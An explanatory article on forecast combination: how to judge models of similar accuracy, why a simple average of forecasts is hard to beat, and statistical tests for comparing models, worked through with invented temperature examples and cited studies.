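# Choosing among or combining forecasting models of similar accuracy

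## What is the problem of choosing among equally good forecasting models?

A numerical forecasting model is a procedure that uses information available today to predict a quantity not yet known, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature or next quarter's economic growth. Some models solve physical equations. A weather model, for example, starts from the present state of the atmosphere and calculates how the air will move, warm and cool over the following days. Other models are statistical. An analyst picks a formula, such as a straight line through past sales, and sets its constants to match past data. Machine-learning models are also fitted to past data, but their formulas are far more flexible, so the analyst decides much less about the form of the relationship in advance.

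Forecasters usually have several models. An economist may have a dozen for inflation, and their past accuracy is often so similar that nobody can say with confidence which will do best next time. The economist can pick one, average them all equally, or give more weight to those with better records. Researchers have compared these options since the 1960s and repeatedly found that the equal average is hard to beat. The literature is still growing, and *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that 13.8 percent of the 2021 forecasting papers in a major journal index dealt with combining.

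### How forecasters measure accuracy

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If a model forecasts 20 degrees and the temperature reaches 21, the error is +1. A forecast that is too high has a negative error. A model's bias is its average error over many forecasts. A model with zero bias is called unbiased, but it can still make large errors, because errors of +10 and −10 average to zero.

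A measure of accuracy therefore has to stop errors of opposite sign from cancelling. The mean absolute error (MAE) does this by dropping the signs before averaging. The mean squared error (MSE) squares each error first, so that one error of 4 counts as much as sixteen errors of 1. Lower is better for both. Most of the theory of combining uses the MSE, partly because it splits into two pieces:

MSE = bias² + variance of the errors

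The variance measures how widely the errors scatter around their average, and its square root is the standard deviation. For an unbiased model, the MSE equals the variance.

An MSE is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the units and on how hard the quantity is to predict. Skill compares it with the error of a simple baseline, such as the long-run average for the date, and is the percentage by which the forecast's error is lower. Ideally, one would judge forecasts by the results of the decisions people base on them. The econometrician Clive Granger argued for this, as Clements (2017) recounts in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*.

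Any measure of accuracy is most useful when calculated out of sample, that is, on outcomes that were not used to build the model. A sufficiently flexible formula can fit almost any past record, including its chance variations, and still forecast badly. Weights for combining forecasts can also fit the past well and perform badly later. Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, describe a common procedure in which the forecaster fits the models to early data, estimates the weights from later forecasts whose outcomes are known (the training sample), and then forecasts outcomes that are not yet known. The forecaster can repeat this as new observations arrive, either keeping all the old ones or dropping the oldest.

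### What comparable accuracy looks like

Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, forecast the maximum temperature on six days. The numbers are invented; the errors are in brackets.

| Day | Outcome | X | Y | Z | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 20 (+1) | 23 (−2) | 18 (+3) | X |
| 2 | 17 | 20 (−3) | 18 (−1) | 19 (−2) | Y |
| 3 | 22 | 21 (+1) | 20 (+2) | 22 (0) | Z |
| 4 | 19 | 19 (0) | 21 (−2) | 21 (−2) | X |
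| 5 | 25 | 22 (+3) | 22 (+3) | 23 (+2) | Z |
| 6 | 18 | 20 (−2) | 17 (+1) | 20 (−2) | Y |
| Bias | | 0.00 | +0.17 | −0.17 | |
| MAE | | 1.67 | 1.83 | 1.83 | |
| MSE | | 4.00 | 3.83 | 4.17 | |

Y has the lowest MSE and X the lowest MAE, while each model is closest on two of the six days. A baseline forecast of 20 degrees every day would have an MSE of 7.33, so the MSE skill of X, Y and Z is 45, 48 and 43 percent. Someone forced to choose on this record would probably choose Y. But without the first day, the MSEs are 4.6 for X, 3.8 for Y and 3.2 for Z, so that one day moves Z from first to last.

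Near-ties also occur in comparisons with much more data than this six-day record. In *Empirical Comparison of Models for Short Range Forecasting*, four of the seasonal models tested were about equally accurate on most of the sixty-three monthly sales series. Peel (1988), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, treated it as well known that no single agency dominated in forecasting the British economy.

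The standard example from here on uses two more invented models, A and B. Both are unbiased. A's errors have a standard deviation of 1.0 and B's of 1.1, so their MSEs are 1.00 and 1.21. Their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Error correlation, written ρ (rho), runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly two forecasts tend to miss in the same direction at the same time. At 0.8, when A's forecast is too low, B's usually is too. This value is realistic because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the models in a pool usually share much of their data and use similar methods.

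A is the better model, and anyone with an unlimited record of forecasts could tell, but its advantage on any single occasion is small. If the errors are normally distributed, A comes closer to the outcome about 55 times in 100.

### The pool and the three options

The pool is the set of forecasts available to choose from or combine, and m is their number. Meteorologists would call many such pools ensembles, but they also use that word for repeated runs of a single model. Because nobody knows the present state of the atmosphere exactly, weather centres run one model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The spread of the runs indicates how much a small uncertainty today will matter in five days. Every run uses the same equations, so averaging the runs does not remove a flaw in the equations. A multi-model ensemble is a set of forecasts from differently built models, whose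 flaws may differ. With this kind of ensemble, a forecaster has to decide which model to trust and how much.

Each of the three options amounts to a way of setting weights in one formula:

combined forecast = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₘfₘ

Here f₁ to fₘ are the forecasts and w₁ to wₘ are their weights, which add up to one. If the weights are also fixed, a combination of unbiased forecasts is itself unbiased.

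Selecting a single model means giving it a weight of 1 and all the others 0. One model is easier to explain and maintain than ten, but the accuracy of the forecast then depends on having picked the right one. Wang and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty: the data may be unrepresentative, the estimates of the model's constants may be inaccurate, and the form of the model may be wrong.

The simple average, also called equal weighting, gives each forecast the weight 1/m. If A's forecast is 20 and B's is 22, the combined forecast is 21. Once the forecaster has chosen the pool, this method requires no estimation and ignores past accuracy. For the six days in the table, the average of X, Y and Z has an MSE of 2.56, compared with 3.83 for the best single model, but the data are invented, so we can't infer from them how often averaging beats the best model. Makridakis and Winkler, in *Averages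 of Forecasts* (1983), considered averaging a reasonable practical choice when nobody can identify a true model or a single best method.

With performance weights, the forecaster uses past errors to give larger weights to the forecasts that did better, while still including the others. A might get 0.55 and B 0.45, which would turn forecasts of 20 and 22 into 20.9. Several of the many formulas for these weights are based on the optimal weights, which would give the lowest MSE if the forecaster knew the errors' true variances and correlations.

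In theory, a forecaster who chooses the weights well should never do worse than one who averages the models or selects one of them. Averaging is the case where all the weights are equal, and selecting is the case where one model gets a weight of 1 and the rest get 0.

### From airline passengers to a puzzle

The difficulty with that argument was known before forecasting became a discipline. In 1818 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a formula for combining two estimates of the same quantity, but concluded that it had no practical use because nobody knew the distribution of the errors. Clemen (1989) includes the episode in *Combining forecasts*, a review of the field's first two decades.

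The modern literature started in 1963, when the statistician George Barnard compared two methods of forecasting, a month ahead, the miles flown by the world's airline passengers. Exponential smoothing, the older method, averages past values and gives recent months the most weight. The Box–Jenkins method, then new, fits equations that link each month's value to earlier values and earlier errors. Box–Jenkins was more accurate than exponential smoothing, but a simple average of the two forecasts was more accurate than either. Granger remarked in *Combining Forecasts* (1989, reprinted 2001) that Barnard might have concluded that the less accurate method should be discarded, but did not.

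If equal weights helped, better-chosen weights might help more. John Bates and Granger pursued this idea with airline data in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, reprinted in Granger 2001). They tried several ways of setting the weights from each method's past errors and found that the combined forecasts could have a lower MSE than either original set. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, credits them with the first general analysis of the problem.

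They argued against discarding the less accurate forecast because it "nearly always contains some useful independent information". It may use variables that the better forecast omits, or assume a different relationship between the variables. They were more cautious about the second case, where combining the forecasts can improve on the best single one but does not necessarily do so. They accepted that choosing the best forecast has some merit when the main purpose is analysis rather than prediction.

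A smaller example in the same paper shows that the model with the better record over eleven years can still be the wrong one to choose. Two trends were fitted to an index of output in the gas, electricity and water sector, one with constant absolute growth (a straight line) and one with constant percentage growth (an exponential curve). Each year's forecast uses only data up to the year before. Hendry and Clements recalculated the errors year by year. From 1950 to 1960 the straight line was much more accurate, with an MSE of 2.1 against 6.4. Then output began to rise faster, and from 1961 to 1965 the line's MSE was about 48, while the curve's was under 3.

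Over the whole period, the curve has an MSE of 5.3, and a mixture with a weight of 0.16 on the line lowers it to 4.9. This modest gain requires hindsight, because the weight comes from all sixteen errors, including those the forecaster had yet to make. The line's forecasts were too low on average and the curve's were too high, so mixing them offset the two biases. When Hendry and Clements corrected each forecast for the model's average past error before mixing them, the curve alone had an MSE of 4.8, and no mixture with positive weights on both did better.

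Bates and Granger knew that the relative performance of two methods can change, and Clements notes that they proposed several ways to let the weights change with past errors. They also tested both estimates of the optimal weights and weights that were not optimal even in theory. So their 1969 study already covered the difference between the best weights and the weights one can actually calculate.

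Some statisticians objected to combining forecasts at all. When Paul Newbold and Granger published further comparisons in 1974, several discussants replied that if a second forecast improves a Box–Jenkins forecast, the Box–Jenkins model must be misspecified, implying that the forecaster should build a better model. This reasoning is hard to fault, because for a stable process, no combination has a lower expected MSE than the forecast from the correct model using all the available information. But it is not much help to a forecaster who has several imperfect models and limited time.

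By 1989 Clemen could list more than 200 works on combining forecasts, and it was clear that combining tended to help. It was still unexplained why the simple average did so well against methods designed to improve on it, and Clemen asked both why this happens and under what conditions other methods work better. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, found the same pattern in economic data and named it the forecast combination puzzle. The term now refers to the repeated finding that simple averages match or beat combinations with estimated weights.

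Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues write in *The forecast combination puzzle* that a forecaster who knew the variances and correlations of the forecast errors could derive weights that no other fixed weights, including equal ones, could beat. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate these quantities from past errors, and a simple average of the forecasts often does better than a combination that uses the estimated weights.

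## Can past accuracy show which model will be best next time?

Past accuracy can identify the better of two models when the gap in accuracy is large or the record is long. For models as close as A and B, a forecaster would need hundreds of past forecasts, and most economic records are much shorter. Even a long record helps only if the models' relative accuracy stays the same.

### Testing the difference between two models

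The standard comparison starts from the loss differential d, which is one model's loss minus the other's for the same outcome. A loss is the penalty for an error, here the squared error. In the temperature example, subtracting Y's squared errors from X's gives −3, 8, −3, −4, 0 and 3 over the six days. The average is 0.17 in Y's favour, which is very small compared with how much the daily values vary.

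Working with the daily differences between two models' scores is better than comparing two separate averages, because a day that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and subtraction removes much of this shared difficulty. Jolliffe and Ebert, in *How do I know whether one forecast system performs significantly better*, calculate that when two models' scores have a correlation of 0.875, the confidence interval for the difference is half as wide as the interval for either score alone. The two separate intervals can therefore overlap even when the difference is significant.

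The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano turned this comparison into a test in 1995. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, a guide to software for such tests, give the statistic as

DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

where d̄ is the average loss differential, n is the number of forecasts and V is the variance of d. If the two models had equal expected losses, DM would fall outside ±1.96 about 5 percent of the time in a long record, so forecasters usually call a value beyond those limits significant. For X and Y, V is 17.8 and DM is 0.10. The test needs only the two sets of losses, so it also works for two combinations of the same models.

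The formula needs a correction when the forecaster looks more than one period ahead. Twelve-month inflation forecasts made in January and February cover eleven of the same months, so an unexpected jump in oil prices affects both. Their loss differentials tend to be similar, and the second adds less information than an independent one would. For forecasts h periods ahead, Diebold and Mariano therefore used

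V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

where γ₀ is the variance of d and γₖ is the covariance between values of d that are k periods apart. Positive covariances make V larger and DM smaller. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) uses this version for forecasts of Canadian unemployment and inflation up to twelve months ahead.

Covariance estimates are rough when records are short. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that V is frequently negative, which a true variance cannot be. A common small-sample correction, from 1997, multiplies DM by √[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n] and replaces the normal distribution with the t distribution, which has wider limits. For X and Y, the correction lowers DM from 0.10 to 0.09.

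Even the corrected test finds a difference between equally accurate forecasts too often. When Shin and Schor simulated pairs of such forecasts, with 75 forecasts made twelve periods ahead, the original test found a significant difference about 16 percent of the time and the corrected one about 11 percent, instead of the intended 5 percent. Newer versions that allow for the uncertainty in V stayed close to 5 percent. The versions can also give different results for real forecasts. Shin and Schor compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, with a forecast of no change in US growth. Over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016, the survey's forecasts for the current quarter were significantly better according to three older versions of the test, but not according to four newer ones.

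### How long a record would A and B need?

Let d be B's squared error minus A's, and suppose that the errors are normally distributed and independent from one occasion to the next. The expected value of d is 1.21 − 1.00 = 0.21. Its variance is

2 × 1.00² + 2 × 1.21² − 4 × 0.8² × 1.00 × 1.21 = 1.83

so its standard deviation is 1.35, more than six times the difference the forecaster is trying to detect. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, the forecaster needs

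n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.83 / 0.21² ≈ 325

forecasts, where 0.84 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 80 percent of the time. That is 27 years of monthly forecasts or 81 years of quarterly ones. If the two models' errors were uncorrelated, it would take about 875 forecasts, because shared difficulty would no longer cancel.

| Past forecasts | Chance that B has the better record | Chance that A is significantly better |
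|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 7% |
| 40 | 16% | 16% |
| 100 | 6% | 34% |
| 325 | under 1% | 80% |

Even a short record helps in choosing a model. After ten forecasts, picking the model with the lower past MSE selects A, the better model, about 69 percent of the time. This rule gives the next forecast an expected MSE of 1.065, compared with 1.105 for tossing a coin and 1.00 for knowing that A is better.

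A significant test result can also favour the worse model. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) calls this a type III error. With ten forecasts from A and B, it happens less than 1 percent of the time, but significant results are so rare that about one in eleven favours B, the worse model.

Very short records can make a poor forecast look better than the best possible one. Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, simulated outcomes from a known equation and compared that equation's forecasts with the average of two cruder forecasts. Over five outcomes, the average of the crude forecasts had the lower MSE more than 40 percent of the time. Fewer than 4 percent of the cases were significant under the Diebold–Mariano test, so using the test here would usually have prevented reading too much into five outcomes.

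The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as evidence that two models are equally good. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares two kinds of neural network with the forecast that tomorrow's S&P 500 index will equal today's. The networks had larger squared errors over 966 trading days, but the differences were not significant (DM statistics of 1.35 and 1.15). The paper attributes the lack of significance to low power, not to equal accuracy.

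### One storm, many forecasts

The figure of 325 assumes that every forecast provides independent evidence. If two models each forecast a hurricane's track every six hours for a week, they produce 28 pairs of forecasts. But an error in one model's forecast of the high-pressure area steering the storm may make most of its 28 track forecasts wrong in the same direction. The comparison would then mainly show which model handled that one weather pattern better.

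If neighbouring values of d have a correlation of r, and the correlation fades steadily as the values get further apart, n forecasts provide about as much evidence as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. With r at 0.7, the 28 forecasts are equivalent to about five independent ones. With r at 0.5, comparing A and B takes 975 forecasts instead of 325.

Even a weak correlation between successive days can change whether a difference in accuracy is statistically significant. Jolliffe and Ebert give an example with two temperature forecasts over 59 days, whose mean absolute errors differ by 0.9 degrees. They calculate a margin of ±0.77 and call the difference significant, but this margin treats the days as independent. If the daily differences in absolute error had a correlation of only 0.2 from one day to the next, the margin would widen to about ±0.95, and the 0.9-degree difference would no longer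 be significant.

The long-run variance in the Diebold–Mariano test is meant to account for persistent differences between the models' losses. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) describes the effect as treating such differences as noisier evidence. But the correction requires enough separate events to estimate the persistence. Ten years of quarterly data with one recession contain 40 forecasts but only one example of how the models compare in a recession.

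### Picking the best of many

With a larger pool, the forecaster also has to allow for luck in the winning record. Suppose ten models are equally good, each with an error standard deviation of 1.0 and a correlation of 0.8 between any two models' errors. After 20 independent occasions, the lowest of the ten past MSEs will average about 0.73. The expected MSE of that model's next forecast is still 1.00, because the luck that put it first doesn't carry over. With uncorrelated errors, the models' records would differ more, and the lowest past MSE would average about 0.57. To estimate the winner's accuracy fairly, the forecaster has to use outcomes that weren't used to choose it.

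Testing every pair doesn't solve the problem. Ten models make 45 pairs, and some differences may be significant by chance. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, proposed a procedure that lists the models the data cannot separate from the best:

1. Start with all the models.
2. Test whether all the remaining models have the same expected loss.
3. If the test rejects equality, remove the model whose average loss is furthest above the group's average, relative to the standard error of that difference. Then repeat the test.
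4. Stop when the test no longer rejects equality, and keep the models that remain.

The critical values come from repeatedly resampling blocks of consecutive periods, which preserves much of the dependence within the record. If every test uses the 5 percent level, the final set has at least a 95 percent probability of containing the best model when the record is long. The set stays large when the data are uninformative, so a model can remain in it because the record is too short to rule it out.

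Hansen and colleagues applied the procedure to 19 models of US consumer price inflation, most of them from earlier work by Stock and Watson. At the 75 percent confidence level, only seven models remained for 1970 to 1983, when inflation was volatile, and 18 remained for 1984 to 1996, when it was much calmer. To show whether the ranking persisted, the table gives each model's root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE, with its rank among the 19 in brackets.

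| Basis of the inflation forecast | 1970–83 | 1984–96 |
|---|---|---|
| Building permits | 2.11 (1) | 1.58 (16) |
| Manufacturing and trade, relative to trend | 2.20 (3) | 1.70 (18) |
| Unemployment rate | 2.64 (13) | 1.39 (6) |
| Past year's inflation, unchanged | 2.80 (15) | 1.21 (1) |
| Inflation's own past values (autoregression) | 2.80 (16) | 1.33 (3) |
| Last month's inflation, unchanged | 3.29 (19) | 2.14 (19) |

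Across all 19 models, the correlation between the two sets of ranks is −0.09, so the earlier ranking did not help predict the later one. Sampling noise does not fully explain this, because the forecast that repeats the past year's inflation was outside even the 90 percent confidence set for 1970–83. Someone using this test in 1984 would have had statistical grounds for discarding the model that ranked first in the later period.

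This is a hard test of whether accuracy rankings persist, because inflation is known to have begun behaving differently between the two periods, and most of the differences in accuracy in the later period were too small to detect. It also covers only one variable in one country. The least accurate model in the earlier period was, however, also the least accurate in the later one, by a wide margin.

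### Choosing by current conditions

Average accuracy may be the wrong guide to which model will be best next time. If model A does better in expansions and model B in recessions, their average losses can be equal, but a forecaster who knows the state of the economy can easily choose between them. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003) develops a test for this situation, with the null hypothesis that nothing known today helps predict which of the two forecasts will be more accurate.

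*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) writes the Giacomini–White and Diebold–Mariano tests as similar regressions. In the Diebold–Mariano test, the analyst regresses the loss differential, d, on a constant and checks whether the constant is zero. In the Giacomini–White test, the analyst adds information available before the outcome, such as the previous value of d or a recession indicator, and checks whether all the coefficients are zero. If any is nonzero, the fitted equation predicts the next value of d, and the forecaster can choose the model with the lower predicted loss.

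Giacomini and White tried this on eight US economic series, with forecasts 1, 6 and 12 months ahead. For the four price indexes, methods that used well over a hundred other variables were mostly indistinguishable in accuracy from a simple autoregression. For the four measures of real activity, such as industrial production and employment, one of these methods, Bayesian shrinkage, beat the autoregression in 11 of 12 comparisons. But for industrial production one month ahead, the decision rule selected Bayesian shrinkage in every month from 1972 to 1998, so current conditions never changed the choice. They also estimated the rule from the same period in which they examined its choices, so the results don't show how much it would have helped a forecaster at the time.

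The test also has a theoretical problem. In *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, Zhu and Timmermann (2020) prove that the null hypothesis cannot hold when forecasters re-estimate their models on a moving window of recent data, the setting Giacomini and White designed the test for. Rejecting the null is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster has found a useful rule for switching.

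Conditional selection also leaves less data for comparing the models. If a tenth of the record falls in recessions, the forecaster has only that tenth to learn which model does better in a recession. A retailer with thousands of sales series can get around this by choosing a model for each series based on features such as how seasonal or erratic it is. The retailer can then learn from many similar products instead of needing a long record for each one. This works only if the features predict which model will do better, which the retailer can check on products left out when making the rule.

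Requiring a significant difference in past accuracy before choosing a more complex model may not improve forecasts. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, simulated 1,000 series from an equation fitted to US output growth. They compared two rules: always choose the model with the lower past MSE, or choose the more complex model only if its past MSE is significantly lower. With 100 observations per series, the MSEs of the two rules' forecasts differed by about 0.1 percent. Each rule gave the better forecast for about 12 percent of the series, and they gave the same forecast for the rest. Costantini and Kunst concluded that the test "helps as much as tossing a coin". In another of their experiments, requiring significance improved the forecasts, but by less with 200 observations than with 100.

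### Close competitors and large differences

When forecasters say that no method can tell in advance which model will be best, they are making an empirical claim about models with similar accuracy. Whether the claim is true depends on how similar the models are, how long their record is and how much conditions change.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and colleagues published in the 1990s, don't show that two particular models will be equally accurate on real data, or that nobody can find out which is better. People sometimes cite them for such claims because, in the version for prediction, all methods have the same expected accuracy on new cases when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. Suppose someone records whether each of ten days is wet or dry and wants to forecast the eleventh. If every possible sequence of eleven days is equally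 likely, the eleventh day is wet in exactly half of the sequences that start with the recorded ten, so any forecasting rule has a 50% chance of being right. Under that assumption, past weather contains no information about future weather, but in reality it does.

Large differences take fewer forecasts to detect. If B's errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1.1, about 32 independent forecasts would be enough for 80 percent power. Shin and Schor reproduce an evaluation that found both large and small differences, using the Survey of Professional Forecasters' forecasts of US output growth from 1985 to 2007, about 90 quarters. For one to four quarters ahead, the survey's RMSE was 22 to 26 percent below that of the no-change forecast, and the difference was significant at every horizon. Its RMSE was less than 8 percent below those of two simple autoregressions, and none of these differences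 was significant. By 2008 there were therefore good grounds for dropping the no-change forecast but not the autoregressions.

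## Why does averaging forecasts reduce error?

A forecaster who cannot tell which of several models is best can average their forecasts instead of choosing one. Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. For squared errors, the amount by which the forecasts differ from one another exactly determines the gain.

### One outcome, several forecasts

Let y be the outcome, f₁ to fₘ the forecasts and f̄ their simple average. Each forecast's error equals the average's error minus the forecast's distance from the average:

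y − fᵢ = (y − f̄) − (fᵢ − f̄)

Squaring both sides gives

(y − fᵢ)² = (y − f̄)² − 2(y − f̄)(fᵢ − f̄) + (fᵢ − f̄)²

The next step is to average this over all m forecasts. The first term on the right is the same for every forecast, so it doesn't change. The middle term disappears because the distances fᵢ − f̄ add up to zero. This leaves

mean of (y − fᵢ)² = (y − f̄)² + mean of (fᵢ − f̄)²

and therefore

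(y − f̄)² = mean of (y − fᵢ)² − mean of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the spread of the forecasts around their average. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called this spread the ambiguity, and the result is usually called the ambiguity decomposition. It holds on every occasion, whatever the forecasts' biases and correlations.

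The first two days of the temperature example show both terms at work (figures rounded).

| | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 21 | 17 |
| Forecasts from X, Y and Z | 20, 23, 18 | 20, 18, 19 |
| Average forecast | 20.33 | 19 |
| Members' average squared error | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Spread | 4.22 | 0.67 |
| Squared error of the average | 0.44 | 4.00 |

The members were equally inaccurate on both days. On day 1 their forecasts fell on both sides of the outcome, and the average came closer than any of them. On day 2 all three were too high, so little of their error cancelled, and Y's forecast of 18 was closer than the average. Over all six days the members' MSEs average 4.00 and the spread averages 1.44, so the average forecast has an MSE of 4.00 − 1.44 = 2.56.

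Since the spread can't be negative, the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. Averaging therefore does at least as well as you would expect from picking a member at random, and it never does worse than the worst member. *Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) extends this guarantee to every convex loss, meaning any loss where the penalty for the average of two forecasts is never more than the average of their two penalties. Absolute error is one such loss. The gain can still be zero, as on day 2, when the members' absolute errors were 3, 1 and 2 and the average forecast's was 2, the same as their mean.

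The guarantee doesn't mean that the average will beat the best member, or even most members. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found that the average of a real crowd beat every individual in under 2 percent of forecasts, and beat most individuals in under 70 percent. The first figure is weaker evidence against averaging than it seems, because in a large group someone will nearly always land closer to a single outcome by luck. Similarly, *To combine or not to combine* (2005), which used 3,003 series from a forecasting competition, found that the best individual forecasts did as well as the best combinations only when the best were identified using the outcomes.

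A forecaster can calculate the spread before the outcome is known, and so knows how much lower the average forecast's squared error will be than the members' average squared error, but not how large either will be. Forecasts that agree closely may all be wrong, and forecasts often disagree most when the quantity is hard to predict. Reia and Fontanari found that crowds with more varied estimates tended to have larger errors. This is consistent with the decomposition, since the members' average squared error can grow by more than the spread.

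For the same reason, making forecasts differ is useful only if they don't lose too much accuracy. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five neural networks to reproduce a simple curve from 200 examples, and withheld a different 40 examples from each network to make them disagree more. They expected each network to become less accurate and the average to improve, but the average was about as accurate as when every network had all 200 examples.

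### Correlated errors and the floor

To predict how much averaging will gain over many occasions, one has to assume something about the errors. Suppose m unbiased forecasts all have the error variance σ², and the errors of any two have the correlation ρ. The average's error is the average of the m errors. Its variance is the sum of all their variances and covariances divided by m². There are m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

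MSE of the average = [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²]/m² = σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m

The MSE of the average can also be written as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m. Adding forecasts shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, so with a positive correlation the MSE never falls below ρσ². In the table, σ² is 1.

| Number of forecasts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
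| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Floor | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

At a correlation of 0.8, averaging any number of forecasts lowers the MSE by at most 20 percent and the RMSE by at most 11 percent. Whatever the correlation, two forecasts achieve half of the maximum reduction in MSE, five achieve 80 percent and ten achieve 90 percent. Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, also concludes that forecasts beyond about the tenth add little. Käso's formula allows variances and correlations to differ by replacing σ² with the average variance and ρσ² with the average covariance. With ten forecasts, the average variance has a weight of 10 percent and the average covariance 90 percent.

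Another measure of the loss from correlation is the number of independent forecasts that would do as well. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For m forecasts with equal variances and a common correlation ρ, that number is m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 1.22 independent ones, and adding more forecasts with the same correlation can't raise this above 1.25.

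High correlations don't necessarily mean that the forecasters copy one another or use the same methods. Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, splits each forecast error into a shock that nobody could have predicted and the forecaster's own mistake. All the forecasters miss the shock. Even if their own mistakes are independent, their errors then have the correlation

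ρ = variance of the shock / (variance of the shock + variance of a forecaster's own mistake)

In this case the floor ρσ² is the variance of the shock. Averaging removes the forecasters' individual mistakes but not the shock, which none of them could predict. If the forecasters share some mistakes, for example because they all rely on the same faulty data, the floor is higher.

Real forecast errors are often highly correlated. In *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (2011), Elliott calculated the correlations for 1,229 pairs of participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using their forecasts of US output since 1980. Few correlations were below 0.4, only one was negative, and the most common values were close to one. Paired forecasters also tended to have similar error variances. For pools like this one, the columns for 0.5 and 0.8 are a better guide than the column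 for zero.

### When does the average beat the better forecast?

For two unbiased forecasts with error standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the average has an MSE of

(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)/4

Let the first forecast be the better one, and let r be the ratio σ₂/σ₁. The average beats the better forecast if its MSE is below σ₁². Dividing by σ₁² and multiplying by 4 turns this condition into

1 + r² + 2ρr < 4

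Moving the 1 to the right and adding ρ² to both sides gives (r + ρ)² < ρ² + 3, so

r < −ρ + √(ρ² + 3)

If two forecasts have uncorrelated errors, their simple average is more accurate than the better one as long as the worse one's error standard deviation is less than 1.73 times the better one's. This limit falls to 1.30 at a correlation of 0.5, 1.11 at 0.8, and 1 at a correlation of 1, where the average can't be more accurate. Li, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Second Order Statistics Analysis and Comparison between Arithmetic and Geometric Average Fusion*, derive an equivalent condition and point out that if one MSE is more than nine times the other, the average can't be more accurate than the better forecast at any correlation.

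A and B, with a ratio of 1.1 and a correlation of 0.8, just pass. Their average has an MSE of

(1.00 + 1.21 + 2 × 0.8 × 1.0 × 1.1)/4 = 0.9925

compared with 1.00 for A. The margin is so thin that a small change in either number would reverse the result. If B's standard deviation were 1.2, the average's MSE would be 1.09, and if the correlation were 0.85, it would be 1.02.

The limit is tight because A and B share most of their error. Their errors have a covariance of 0.88. If this is the variance of a shock that both models miss, the remaining error has a variance of 0.12 for A and 0.33 for B, which is 2.75 times as large. Averaging can reduce only these remainders, which are much less equal than the total error variances. Hendry and Clements found the corresponding limit for two models that each omit the variables the other uses. If the two sets of variables are uncorrelated, the average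 beats the better model when the variances due to the omitted variables are within a factor of three of each other.

Averaging helps more when the forecaster doesn't know which model is better. Someone who chooses a model based on ten past forecasts can expect an MSE of 1.065. Averaging lowers that by about 7 percent and requires no past forecasts. A forecaster who knew that A was better could simply use A, since averaging would lower the MSE by only 0.75 percent, which is hardly worth running a second model.

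For larger pools, Käso gives a sufficient condition that is stricter than necessary. Let m be the number of forecasts and q the lowest MSE in the pool divided by the highest. If no correlation is negative, the average is at least as good as every member whenever the average correlation is at most (mq − 1)/(m − 1). For ten forecasts with MSEs ranging from 1.00 to 1.21, this limit is 0.81.

Adding more models to an average does not by itself ensure that it will beat every individual model. Chan and Pauwels argue that a single model is unlikely to keep outperforming the average as more models are added. Käso objects that this explanation works for uncorrelated errors, where the average's MSE falls towards zero, but not for the correlated errors that forecasters usually face. If the other models have MSEs of 1 and their errors have correlations of 0.8, a model with an MSE of 0.7 will beat their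 average no matter how many of them there are.

### What averaging cannot remove

If every model forecasts one degree too low on average, the combined forecast will too. The formula for the floor assumes unbiased forecasts, and a shared bias b raises the floor by b². *Decision System Engineering* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to committees of evaluators, says that averaging leaves the common part of their bias unchanged. Biases in opposite directions cancel, as they did for the straight line and the curve in Bates and Granger's output data. An unexpected change in the economy can have much the same effect as a shared bias because, as Hendry and Clements note, most forecasts then miss in the same direction.

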